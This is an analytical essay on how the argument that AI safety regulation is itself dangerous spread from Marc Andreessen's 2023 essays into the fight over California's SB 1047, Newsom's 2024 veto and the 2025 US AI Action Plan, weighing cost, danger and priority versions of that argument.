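# How the claim that AI caution is the real danger entered government policy, 2023 to 2025

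## What the claim says and what official policy said in 2023

In 2023, governments that discussed advanced artificial intelligence (AI) focused mostly on its promise and the harm it might do. By 2025, officials in several of these governments were also describing safety rules, and sometimes fear of AI itself, as a threat to prosperity, security or their country's global rank. This claim has weaker and stronger forms, and evidence for a weak form often doesn't support a strong one.

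For example, the introduction to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, a strategy released on 23 July 2025, says that President Donald Trump "rescinded the Biden Administration's dangerous actions on day one". The main action was Executive Order 14110, President Joe Biden's October 2023 order on AI safety. An executive order is a US president's binding instruction to federal agencies, and a later president can revoke it. According to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *Inside Trump's Ambitious AI Action Plan*, Biden's order emphasised coordination across government, safeguards against harm from AI and building expertise inside agencies.

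In the sentence before it called the precautions "dangerous", the White House quoted Vice President JD Vance, who had told a summit in Paris that onerous regulation would "unfairly benefit incumbents" and paralyse a promising technology. On this account, the danger is that AI arrives late or stays in the hands of firms that are already large. FedScoop reported that the Republican Party had already called Biden's approach dangerous in its 2024 platform, on the ground that it hindered innovation.

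### Three strengths of one claim

Suppose that a legislature is considering a rule under which developers must test a powerful AI model before they release it. Opponents could object with very different force. These sentences are invented:

- Cost argument: "Testing will hold up useful products for six months, and we should ask whether the accidents it prevents are worth the wait."
- Danger argument: "Testing will choke an industry on which our prosperity and our security depend."
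- Priority argument: "We have more to fear from this rule than from any model it might catch."

The cost argument is that AI rules slow useful innovation, and that this loss should be weighed against their safety benefit. Someone who makes it accepts that the rules do some good, and figures could change their mind in either direction. The danger argument is that rules or safety fears themselves threaten prosperity, security or national rank. A minister can make this argument and, in the same speech, warn that AI is dangerous too. The priority argument, the strongest form, adds that caution is a greater threat than AI itself.

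The first way to tell these arguments apart in an official text is by what the official calls a "threat", "risk" or "danger". An official who applies those words to AI, and words like "burden" or "proportionate" to regulation, is making the cost argument at most. One who applies them to regulation, hesitation or fear is making the danger argument. The priority argument also needs a comparison, such as "greater than" or "the biggest risk", and its meaning depends on what is being compared. "Overregulation is the biggest risk to our technology sector" ranks overregulation above other risks to the sector, such as high taxes and expensive electricity, but does not compare it with an AI-assisted attack on a hospital. By this test, the White House passage about Biden's "dangerous actions" makes the danger argument but not the priority argument, because it does not compare those actions with the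 dangers of AI.

Strong language does not always come with strong measures. Rubin, Damle and colleagues (2025) point out in *President Trump's AI Action Plan*, a law firm's briefing, that the 2025 plan is not formally binding. An official may argue that caution is the real danger and change little, or may repeal a law while speaking only of cost.

### The reasons usually given

Officials who make the claim tend to rest it on one or more of three arguments. One is the race argument, that caution at home lets a rival, usually China, take the lead. "America is in a race to achieve global dominance", the White House wrote on the web page for its 2025 plan. According to the plan's introduction, quoted in The Hill, the country with the largest AI industry will set the world's standards and collect the economic and military benefits. The argument works only if a rule slows developers at home by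 a meaningful amount, the rival does not slow down as well, and a lost lead is hard to win back. The first condition gets the least attention. A country that is two years ahead keeps its lead if a testing rule delays its developers by two months, however much the lead is worth.

The incumbent argument is the claim that safety rules protect large firms because small ones cannot afford to comply. An audit costs roughly the same whoever commissions it, so a company with billions in revenue can pay easily, while a start-up may go out of business. The strength of this argument against a particular rule depends on which firms the rule covers. Lawmakers can limit coverage with a compute threshold, which applies a rule to a model only if its training used more than a set number of calculations, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose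 AI models at a given time, takes a great deal of expensive hardware, so a high threshold exempts most small firms. Opponents can reply that hardware gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold covers smaller firms over time, and that small firms build their products on large models and are affected by any restriction on them. Both replies are reasonable, but they are objections to how a threshold is set more than to safety rules in general.

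Another argument in the United States, the patchwork argument, is that differing state laws together impose an unworkable burden. Even if each law were sensible on its own, a company would still have to reconcile dozens of them. The usual remedy is preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. Andrews reported in *White House unveils AI Action Plan* that the 2025 plan included another attempt to stop states from writing their own AI rules. Someone who wanted one strict national law could make the patchwork argument in good faith. On its own, it supports only the cost argument, and presenting differing state laws as a threat to the nation also requires the race argument.

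### The official position in 2023

The Bletchley Declaration is the best single statement of where governments stood in 2023. Britain convened an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, and on the first day 28 countries and the European Union agreed the text (UK government, 2023). The countries included both the United States and China, as well as France, Germany, Italy, India, Japan, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria, Kenya and Rwanda. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

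*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, begins with AI's "enormous global opportunities" and then turns to its risks. The governments single out frontier AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day, along with some narrower systems that could do comparable harm. They are concerned that people might deliberately misuse these systems or lose control of ones that do not act as intended. They say the risks are hard to predict because nobody fully understands what the models can do, and they are particularly worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. In their strongest sentence, they warn of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

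The governments made modest commitments. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop policies at home that "may differ based on national circumstances", support an international research network and meet again in 2024. They said that companies building the most powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and encouraged them to be open about their plans for measuring and limiting dangerous capabilities. The text does not require companies to test models or governments to pass laws. Britain, the host, was in no hurry to legislate.

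The declaration also contains a trace of the cost argument. The governments agreed that countries should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation that maximises benefits and takes account of risks. That clause treats overregulation as something to avoid, but not as a threat. The declaration uses the language of danger only for AI, which makes it a useful baseline for the documents of 2025. It is not the reverse of the priority argument, because the governments never ranked AI's risks above its benefits or called for development to slow.

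The next day, a smaller group went a little further by recognising the importance of working together on safety testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the group as ten governments, the European Union and ten companies, among them OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. China is not on the list. A minister told the UK Parliament that Britain had also launched an AI Safety Institute to test models and do research, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was to lead a report on the state of the science. So the official position of 2023 had some practical measures behind it, most of them meant to gather information.

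### The claim outside government: Andreessen's two essays

The opposing case was already in print by then. Marc Andreessen is a founder of Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. In June 2023 the firm published his essay arguing that developing AI is a "moral obligation" and not a risk to fear. He told an interviewer he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*). He published an angrier manifesto in October, two weeks before the Bletchley summit.

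In his June essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) rejects four of five feared harms: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs or cause crippling inequality. He disputes the first mainly on two grounds. He argues that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, so it has no goals and cannot decide to hurt anyone, and that the people who fear it offer no testable hypothesis. He accepts the fifth harm, that AI will help bad people do bad things, but argues that existing criminal law covers those acts, that defenders can use AI too, and that suppressing a technology made of freely available code would take a police state.

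A prediction about future systems is hard for today's experts to test, but so is Andreessen's confident prediction that nothing of the kind will happen. He also overlooks hardware in his police-state argument. Anyone can study the code, but few organisations can afford to train a frontier model, so a regulator can realistically enforce a compute threshold. Alan Jacobs, who annotated Andreessen's text line by line, complained that Andreessen answers the question of extinction with name-calling. That is partly unfair, because Andreessen makes the two arguments above before he compares AI safety to an apocalyptic cult. Jacobs makes a stronger point when he observes that Andreessen questions the motives of people "paid to be doomers" but never his own, although his firm profits if AI does well.

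Andreessen's version of the incumbent argument uses an idea from economics, Baptists and bootleggers. Sincere Baptists supported Prohibition in the 1920s, and bootleggers got rich from it. In AI, he argues, the Baptists are people who honestly fear disaster, and the bootleggers are chief executives who want the government to license a few large vendors and shut out start-ups and open-source developers. He says the bootleggers usually win even when the Baptists are right, so safety advocates unwittingly help the largest companies. His evidence is that the biggest US banks grew after the Dodd-Frank banking reform of 2010. The timing does little to show that the law caused the growth, and Andreessen concedes that exposing motives does not settle whether the fears are justified.

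The essay ends with China. Andreessen writes that its Communist Party sees AI as a means of controlling its population and intends to spread that model abroad through 5G networks, development loans and consumer apps. He calls the prospect of China, and not the West, achieving global dominance the "single greatest risk of AI". He argues that panic over killer AI would put the West at a disadvantage, so the West should build as fast as it can. This extends the race argument to the priority argument by claiming that caution leads to a Chinese victory, which would be worse than anything else AI might bring. The conclusion depends on how much particular safety rules would slow American companies, which the essay doesn't estimate.

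In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October, Andreessen (2023) adds the argument that slowing AI would cause deaths, because AI could prevent many common causes of death, from car crashes to pandemics. He writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and calls the preventable deaths "a form of murder". A reviewer for Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously proposing to slow AI in science and medicine. The question points to a weakness in the argument, since a rule about testing general-purpose frontier models need not delay software that reads X-rays. But if the remedies come from the frontier models themselves, the delay is real and has to be taken into account.

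The deaths caused by delaying AI have to be weighed against the deaths that caution might prevent. If, to use invented figures, AI at full speed would save a million lives a year and a safety rule delays it by one year, the rule leads to a million deaths. With about eight billion people alive, the rule would still save more lives than it loses on average if it lowers the chance of AI killing everyone by more than one in 8,000. Whether caution kills on balance therefore depends on a small probability that nobody knows how to measure. Andreessen skips this calculation because he had dismissed that probability in June as a "superstitious handwave". Anyone who does not share that view has no reason to accept his charge of murder. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) said the passage on saving lives would have made a powerful case that slowing down is the greater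 risk, had Andreessen not gone on to list "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "risk management" among his enemies.

Parts of Andreessen's manifesto go well beyond economic policy, claiming that societies that stop growing eventually collapse, and that humanity could number 50 billion and settle other planets. These passages come close to a claim that philosophers discuss, that humanity could permanently lose its potential by never building advanced AI. That debate is about the very long run. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts AI with an asteroid: an asteroid would leave a dead planet, whereas AI systems that destroyed humanity might go on to build a civilisation and spread through space. Officials who warn against caution are usually talking about slower growth, lost investment and second place behind China,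 over years or decades. A five-year delay could lose a country its lead, which would be serious on the official version of the claim, but only a permanent halt would take much from a future measured in millions of years.

Andreessen had the ear of Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and was due at Schumer's AI forum on 24 October, eight days after he posted the manifesto, according to Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023). This shows that he had access, but not that the 2025 plan borrowed from him, though some of the reasoning is similar. He had noticed which of his arguments officials responded to. Once someone brings up China and a new cold war, he said in remarks that Mollman (2023) reported in July, "it's a completely different conversation".

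## The campaign against California's SB 1047

Andreessen's firm soon had a specific bill to oppose. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047, which would have made developers test the largest AI models for catastrophic dangers before releasing them. Investors, AI companies and members of Congress warned that it would damage California and the country. Both houses passed it anyway, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The bill's text and the letters for and against it are public, so readers can compare the claims with the bill itself.

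### What the final bill required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have applied to "covered models", those trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP) of computing power costing more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Fine-tuning a covered model, which means training it further on new data, would have created another covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP costing more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would have updated the compute thresholds every year, but the dollar amounts would have changed only with inflation.

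A start-up that spends $20 million on computing power to train its own model from scratch has no developer's duties under the bill, because its spending is far below $100 million. It would remain exempt even once hardware became cheap enough for $20 million to buy 10^26 FLOP, at 20 cents per quintillion (10^18) operations. It is also exempt if it fine-tunes a smaller model that was never covered.

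If the start-up fine-tunes a covered model, it has passed the $10 million mark, so whether it counts as a developer depends on how much compute it uses. Its budget buys the required 3 × 10^25 FLOP only if a quintillion operations cost about 67 cents or less. In that case, the start-up becomes a developer with the full set of duties. If compute costs more, it has none of those duties, and the company that built the original model has to allow for such modified copies in its own testing.

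Under the bill, before training began, a developer had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down promptly and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for danger, what safeguards it would use and when it would shut the model down. The developer had to publish the protocol but could black out trade secrets and anything that might endanger the public. Before release, it had to assess the model, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to prevent a "critical harm". It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. It also had to send the state's Attorney General a yearly statement and report any safety incident to that office within 72 hours. From 2026, it had to hire an independent auditor every year.

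The bill defined critical harm narrowly. The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human supervision and did things that would be crimes if a person did them, as well as other harms of comparable severity. The bill did not hold a developer responsible if the model only supplied information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

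The Attorney General could have sued a developer for breaking these rules. If a violation caused death, injury or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the civil penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, and 30% for a later violation. For a model trained with $100 million of compute, that would have been up to $10 million and then $30 million, on top of any damages. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered how its safety plan compared with those of similar developers.

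SB 1047 would have created a Board of Frontier Models to approve the compute thresholds, audit rules and safety guidance drawn up by the state's Government Operations Agency. The governor would have appointed five of its nine members, including one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and cybersecurity. Legislative leaders would have chosen the other four. Developers would not have needed the board's permission to release a model.

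### How the text changed

Critics were often writing about earlier versions. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists three amended versions from June and early July and two from August.

The June changes followed strong opposition from start-ups. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported that investors, founders and followers of "effective accelerationism", a movement that holds AI is nothing to fear or regulate, had become much more vocal over the previous month. Wiener met founders and promised amendments, which he described in an open letter of 1 July, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024). The most important was the $100 million test, which he added so that the bill would not accidentally cover start-ups. Other amendments clarified that the shutdown duty ended once a model left its developer's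 possession, let the regulator change the compute threshold after 2027 and reserved a board seat for the open-source community.

The August amendments went further. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic (2024), a developer the bill would have covered, had offered to support the bill if lawmakers changed the text. It told Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and what it had asked for. The middle column below shows the bill before those changes, mostly as Andreessen Horowitz (2024) quoted it in a letter to Wiener on 2 August.

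| Point at issue | Text in early August | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's statement to the state | Officer certifies the risks under penalty of perjury | Senior officer signs, with no perjury clause |
| Standard of care | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" to avoid unreasonable risk |
| Fine-tuning threshold | 3 × 10^25 FLOP, no minimum cost | 3 × 10^25 FLOP and more than $10 million |
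| Shutdown duty | Any covered model, on Andreessen Horowitz's reading | Only models and copies the developer controls |
| Regulator | New Frontier Model Division | Government Operations Agency, with the board approving its rules |
| State action before any harm | Wider powers | Penalties only for imminent threats, but injunctions still possible |

The amendments did not address several complaints. Anthropic still disliked the short deadline for reporting incidents, the checks that cloud providers had to make on their customers, and the breadth of the whistleblower protections. The amendments also did not satisfy opponents who thought that states should not regulate frontier models at all.

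### Start-ups and the incumbent argument

Andreessen Horowitz presented itself as the defender of small firms. Its letter, signed by its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, contains the most detailed version of the argument that the bill would favor incumbents. Ramaswamy wrote that large companies have "armies of lawyers" for compliance, while start-ups would have to hire expensive outside counsel. He argued that the $100 million test protected few start-ups, because AI start-ups now routinely raise and spend that much. He also pointed out that the bill set no minimum cost for fine-tuning, and that training compute was growing about fourfold a year, so the thresholds would soon cover many more firms.

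He was right about fine-tuning, and lawmakers added the $10 million minimum later that month. The rest of the argument is weaker. Some start-ups raise more than $100 million, including several in the firm's portfolio, but the bill's $100 million threshold applied to a developer's compute spending on one model, and a company that can pay that much for a single training run can also pay for an audit. Ramaswamy argued that the thresholds already affected firms because at least three existing models had exceeded 3 × 10^25 FLOP. But that threshold was for fine-tuning a model that was already covered, and Wiener wrote in July that no publicly released model had reached the 10^26 FLOP needed to be covered.

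Anjney Midha, a partner at the firm, had made a looser case in June. In Midha (2024), *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, his interviewer suggested that a 1990s Apple Macintosh had enough computing power to count as a national security threat under the bill, and Midha called this a "great historical example". The comparison confuses a computer's speed with the total number of operations used in training, which is what the bill counted. An iPhone 14, at the 15.8 trillion operations a second that Ramaswamy cites, would need about 200,000 years to perform 10^26 operations. Midha also asked whether training costs included salaries and data. The final text counted only the cost of compute.

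According to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, no Big Tech company had publicly supported the bill by the summer. Google opposed it unless lawmakers amended it, IBM opposed it outright, and every major AI company was either lobbying against it or belonged to a trade group that was. Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up incubator Y Combinator both owned stakes in OpenAI. Small firms may still have had reason to fear the bill, but this opposition is hard to reconcile with the idea that large companies wanted it to protect them from competitors.

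Two Democrats in Congress, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), made a subtler version of the argument in a letter to the speaker of the Assembly. They wrote that if only a few large companies had to comply, those companies could gain influence over the regulator and use it to protect their position. Any regulator that deals with a handful of firms faces this risk. The bill would have reduced it by barring board members from having a financial interest in a company the board regulated, but would not have stopped companies from lobbying.

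In the same interview, Midha came closest of all the bill's opponents to the priority argument. Asked about the biggest threats from language models, he said that models going rogue was "highly unlikely" and that "the real threat here" was a government that burdened start-ups and neglected malicious users. He described the bill as "almost an asymmetric warfare against ourselves". He ranked misdirected caution above rogue AI, but not above AI as a whole, because he accepted that criminals were already using AI to attack faster and on a larger scale. He wanted the law to target those criminals and to place no liability on models. The computer scientist Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, also argued that lawmakers should regulate applications of AI and leave the underlying technology alone, which on its own is a cost argument.

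### Whether founders could go to prison

Y Combinator made the most alarming claim when it warned in a letter that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". More than 140 start-ups signed the letter, according to From the New World. Wiener called the claim "categorically false" and a scare tactic.

The bill's text at the time did contain a criminal provision, which required a company officer to certify, under penalty of perjury, what critical harms the model might reasonably cause and how its safety plan might fall short. Wiener replied that perjury means knowingly making a false statement, so a mistaken prediction made in good faith is not a crime. Ramaswamy answered that California law requires only a willingness to commit the act and knowledge of the facts. He wrote that an officer would have to decide which vague and remote risks to list,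 and might face prosecution for leaving one out.

That is a reasonable objection to making people swear to forecasts, and the requirement probably would have led cautious lawyers to list every risk they could think of. But the objection does not support Y Combinator's sentence. A founder who failed to foresee a misuse would not have knowingly certified anything false, and founders below the thresholds would have had nothing to certify. *Lies and deception*, an article on the campaign against the bill, calls Y Combinator's claim "flatly untrue". The perjury clause was removed in August and is not in the final bill.

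Midha also claimed, without support in the bill's text, that developers would have to prove their models "can't possibly be used" for dangerous purposes. The version his firm quoted in August required "reasonable assurance," which it said did not mean full or practical certainty.

Wiener also made an inaccurate claim about the bill. In his July letter he wrote that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed. But Ramaswamy quoted a provision from that summer's text that let courts order a model shut down or deleted, and one of Anthropic's main objections to the same version was that it allowed enforcement before any harm occurred. Anthropic noted that even after the amendments, the Attorney General could seek an injunction before any harm.

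Wiener argued that the bill added little liability because injured people could already sue any developer under ordinary negligence law. Ramaswamy replied that contracts between developers and users usually limit such claims. But the case he quoted is about purely economic losses. It would have given developers little protection from lawsuits by the families of people killed in an attack, who would have signed no contract with them.

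### Open models

An open model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can run and change it. Small companies often rely on these models because they cannot afford to train their own. Zoe Lofgren of San Jose, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, argued in a letter (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024) that developers would stop releasing open models if they were liable for what strangers did with them, and that the companies depending on those models would suffer. She also thought that a "kill switch" would deter entrepreneurs, who would not want to build a product on a model that its maker could turn off.

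Wiener replied in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) that the kill switch requirement covered only models in a developer's possession. Ramaswamy argued that the July text applied this limit to modified copies of a covered model but not to the model itself. The final text attaches the words "controlled by a developer" to both, which settled the dispute in favour of open models. A start-up that had downloaded the weights could have kept using them. One that used a model on the developer's servers could have lost access, as it already could if the developer withdrew the product.

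The critics had a stronger point about release. Developers would have had to consider what others might do to a model afterwards, and the bill's definition of later changes included "removing safeguards against hazardous misuse". A company publishing its weights would therefore have had to ask whether the model was dangerous without its protections. That question is easy to answer for a model with no dangerous abilities, but no safeguard would make it acceptable to openly release one that could give real help to someone making a biological weapon. In practice, the bill would not have affected the open models of 2024 but might have blocked some later ones.

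Whether that would have been a good trade depends on how dangerous those later models would be. Lofgren admitted that the risks might justify such a precaution but thought the evidence was against it. She cited the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency that had recommended in July that the government monitor open models but not restrict them for the time being. Wiener cited the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who expected advanced models to be able to create novel pathogens soon. Both could be right, since the agency was describing the evidence so far and Esvelt was making a forecast. Lofgren and Eshoo also pointed out that people in California could still download a model released in another state.

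The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li published her objections in August. She called the bill "well-meaning", according to a summary reproduced by Public Now, but warned that its penalties and its restrictions on open-source development would harm innovation across the country. Lofgren went beyond this cost argument to a danger argument, writing that the bill could have a "pernicious impact on U.S. competitiveness". She did not oppose regulation, but wanted lawmakers to deal first with harms that had already happened, such as deepfakes and discrimination.

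Wiener answered that California lawmakers handle such problems in separate bills. About 30 AI bills were still moving through the legislature, including measures on sexual deepfakes, election material and automated decisions. He added that some of the companies that opposed SB 1047 also opposed some or all of those bills.

### Firms leaving California

Y Combinator argued that companies outside California would escape the rules, giving companies in the state a reason to leave. Meta also warned that the bill would make the state unfavourable to AI development, according to a Reuters story carried by ThePrint. This is the cost argument, because Reuters describes a concern about the business climate and no wider danger. Midha thought that founders would move abroad and that the US "will lose out". The website that Andreessen Horowitz set up to oppose the bill claimed that it would "let China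 take the lead on AI development", which combines the race and danger arguments.

Wiener said that moving out of California would not exempt a company, because the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state, wherever it had its headquarters. To avoid the bill, a company would have to stop doing business in the world's fifth-largest economy. He also said that people had predicted an exodus when the state passed its data privacy law, but that the industry had stayed.

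The bill does not mention doing business in California, as Ramaswamy noticed, and the final text still defines a developer simply as someone who trains a covered model. He argued that the bill was therefore unconstitutional, because a state may not regulate conduct beyond its borders or burden trade between states without enough local benefit. Moving away might have helped developers if a court had agreed and limited the law to work done in California, but not if it had accepted Wiener's reading. Adding a few words to the definition would have removed much of the doubt.

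Ramaswamy and Lofgren both cited Meta's decision not to release an advanced model in the European Union as evidence that companies withdraw from places with strict rules. Ramaswamy also cited Apple's delay of some AI features there, but according to the headline he cites, the cause was the EU's "big tech law", which is a competition statute, not an AI safety rule. Meta's decision is better evidence, though withholding a product from a market is a smaller step than leaving it. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, published figures of about 111,000 jobs and $24 billion in wages in 2023 for one AI-related part of the economy. Those figures show how much the state had at stake, but not how much of it the bill would have driven away.

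On 7 August 2024, four supporters of the bill responded to these warnings in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*. They were the Turing Award-winning computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the lawyer Lawrence Lessig and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They described the bill as the "bare minimum" for effective regulation, and noted that it had no licensing system and relied on companies to assess their own risks. They also wrote that large developers had already promised to take many of the same measures voluntarily, and that the rules in Europe and China were stricter.

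If the last point is correct, China's developers already face heavier rules, which weakens the race argument. But the professors did not compare the laws to support it, and no one on either side estimated how much time the bill would add to developing a model. The closest thing to an estimate came from Anthropic, which would have had to comply with the bill. It considered the burden "feasible" given the danger and thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", although it was not certain. Anthropic has built its reputation on safety, so other companies might have found compliance harder, but it had no obvious reason to understate its own costs.

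Anthropic also blamed the bill's supporters for part of the opposition, because it thought they had paid too little attention to unnecessary burdens until very late. It feared that clumsy rules would discredit efforts to prevent catastrophes, which is a reason to draft rules carefully rather than do without them.

### National security as a federal matter

OpenAI came out against the bill on 21 August, the day Anthropic wrote to Newsom. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, argued in OpenAI (2024) that national security agencies should handle weapons of mass destruction because they have the expertise and can deal with other governments. He wrote that the country would be less well protected if the states competed for the same few experts. He wanted one set of federal rules instead of a "patchwork of state laws", and thought federal rules would help the US stay ahead of China.

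This was the patchwork argument, which is sensible but limited. Kwon then turned to prosperity, writing that the bill "would threaten that growth, slow the pace of innovation" and cause engineers to leave the state. This is the danger argument but not the priority argument, because he supported the bill's aim of safe frontier models and did not compare the dangers of the bill with those of the models.

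Wiener responded that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That is nearly true. Kwon objected to having state agencies enforce safety plans for weapons risks, but he did not name a duty that OpenAI would find too hard to meet. Wiener had already reminded Lofgren that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, recommended government licensing in 2023, a stricter system than SB 1047.

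The argument for leaving AI regulation to the federal government was much more persuasive because California Democrats in Congress made it. Eight House Democrats from the state asked Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. Two of them, Lofgren and Eshoo, said they had often defended California's laws against federal interference but that this time the state should give way. They wrote that the bill "would be adverse to the national interest" even after the August amendments, and that America's lead over China was "by no means guaranteed". Their claim that caution was dangerous thus relied on the race with China. They still praised the whistleblower protections, the public reporting rules and a planned public computing cluster for researchers.

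Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House, used milder words. In Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024), she calls the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed" and says it would do more harm than good to California's effort to lead in AI while protecting consumers and their data. She firmly opposed the bill, but her argument weighed its drawbacks against its own aims.

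Supporters mostly agreed that federal rules would be better, but they did not expect Congress to pass any. Wiener wrote that, apart from a ban on TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology law since the days of floppy disks. Gandhi, whose group co-sponsored the bill, replied in *Setting the Record Straight* that it was odd for members of a gridlocked Congress to obstruct a state that was ready to act. Anthropic expected serious misuse to become possible within as little as one to three years and doubted that Congress would act in time.

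The bill would have given way to a national law, which weakened the federal argument against it. Under one clause, the act did not apply where federal law preempted it, so Congress could have replaced it at any time. The state's audit rules and safety guidance also had to be consistent with guidance from federal standards bodies. Lofgren complained that this federal guidance did not exist yet and that companies would have to follow it. But the federal standards agency had published a draft in July, and the final text only required developers to consider the guidance, along with industry best practices.

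### Polling and the votes

Supporters claimed that the public was with them. *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024) reports that 77% of likely voters were in favour. Transformer gives the same figure for Californians in general, without naming the poll's sponsor or quoting the question. The wording matters because most people will say yes if asked whether companies should test dangerous technology, and fewer might if the question mentioned lost jobs or China. The figure is good evidence that Californians liked the idea of testing, but much weaker evidence that they had weighed this bill against the objections to it.

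The Senate first passed the bill in May by 32 votes to 1 (Fortune, 2024). The Assembly passed the amended version on 28 August by a final recorded vote of 48–16, though KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’* gave the result as 41–16. The Senate approved the changes the next day by 30 votes to 9. The bill had gained eight opponents in the Senate even though its author had made it milder. The campaign may explain that, but a roll call doesn't record senators' reasons. The bill reached Newsom on 9 September.

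## Newsom's veto and the law that followed

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his short letter to the state Senate, *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He repeated almost none of the opponents' arguments that it would drive companies out of California, harm start-ups and help China.

### The veto message

SB 1047 selected models by computing power and cost. Newsom thought the state might do better to look at "the system's actual risks". He wrote that a law covering only the most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill's standards did not depend on whether a system was used in high-risk settings, involved critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that they applied strictly to "even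 the most basic functions" of a large system.

Newsom argued twice in his veto message that regulation could hold back innovation. He warned of "the potential expense of curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement", and near the end he wrote of guarding against threats "without unnecessarily thwarting the promise of this technology". "Unnecessarily" implies that some lost innovation may be worth accepting. The first phrase fits awkwardly after his point about smaller models, since a law that exempts small models can hardly hold them back. He probably meant that California would lose innovation and still not be safe.

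In much of the letter, Newsom disagreed with the bill's opponents. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted", and rejected the idea that there was no problem to solve. He also disagreed with OpenAI and several congressional Democrats, who wanted states to leave AI regulation to Washington. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. He noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California and concluded that the state had a responsibility to regulate them.

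Newsom used "threat", "dangerous" and "catastrophic" for AI, and "curtailing" and "thwarting" for what regulation might do to innovation. This concern about innovation is the mildest form of the opponents' claim. He came closest to calling the bill itself dangerous when he used the phrase "false sense of security", but his complaint there was that the bill would protect people too little. He did not mention China or the danger of entrenching large firms. Even so, he vetoed the bill, as its opponents wanted.

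Marc Andreessen described the veto in much bolder terms than Newsom had, thanking the governor for "siding with California Dynamism, economic growth, and freedom to compute" (Roll Call, 2024). Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, called the veto a "dangerous gamble with the public's safety" in a statement published with *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office.

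### Newsom's remarks in mid-September

Newsom had sounded more worried about the industry twelve days earlier, on 17 September, when he appeared with Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, at its Dreamforce conference. "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," he said, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024). He added that signing the wrong bills over a few years could have "a profound impact" on the state's competitiveness.

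TechCrunch's *Governor Newsom on California AI bill SB 1047* (2024) reports that Newsom feared the bill would have a chilling effect, "particularly in the open source community", and wanted to weigh demonstrable risks against hypothetical ones. "I can't solve for everything," he said. He signed five other AI bills that day, on problems such as election deepfakes and digital copies of actors.

These remarks resemble the argument that caution is the real danger, because Newsom was talking about California losing its lead. But he also hinted that people had exaggerated how much SB 1047 would disrupt the industry overnight, and his warning was about a series of bad laws over several years. He spoke of a "deep sense of responsibility" to address the more extreme concerns about AI. He may also have been telling his audience what it wanted to hear, as TechCrunch suggested.

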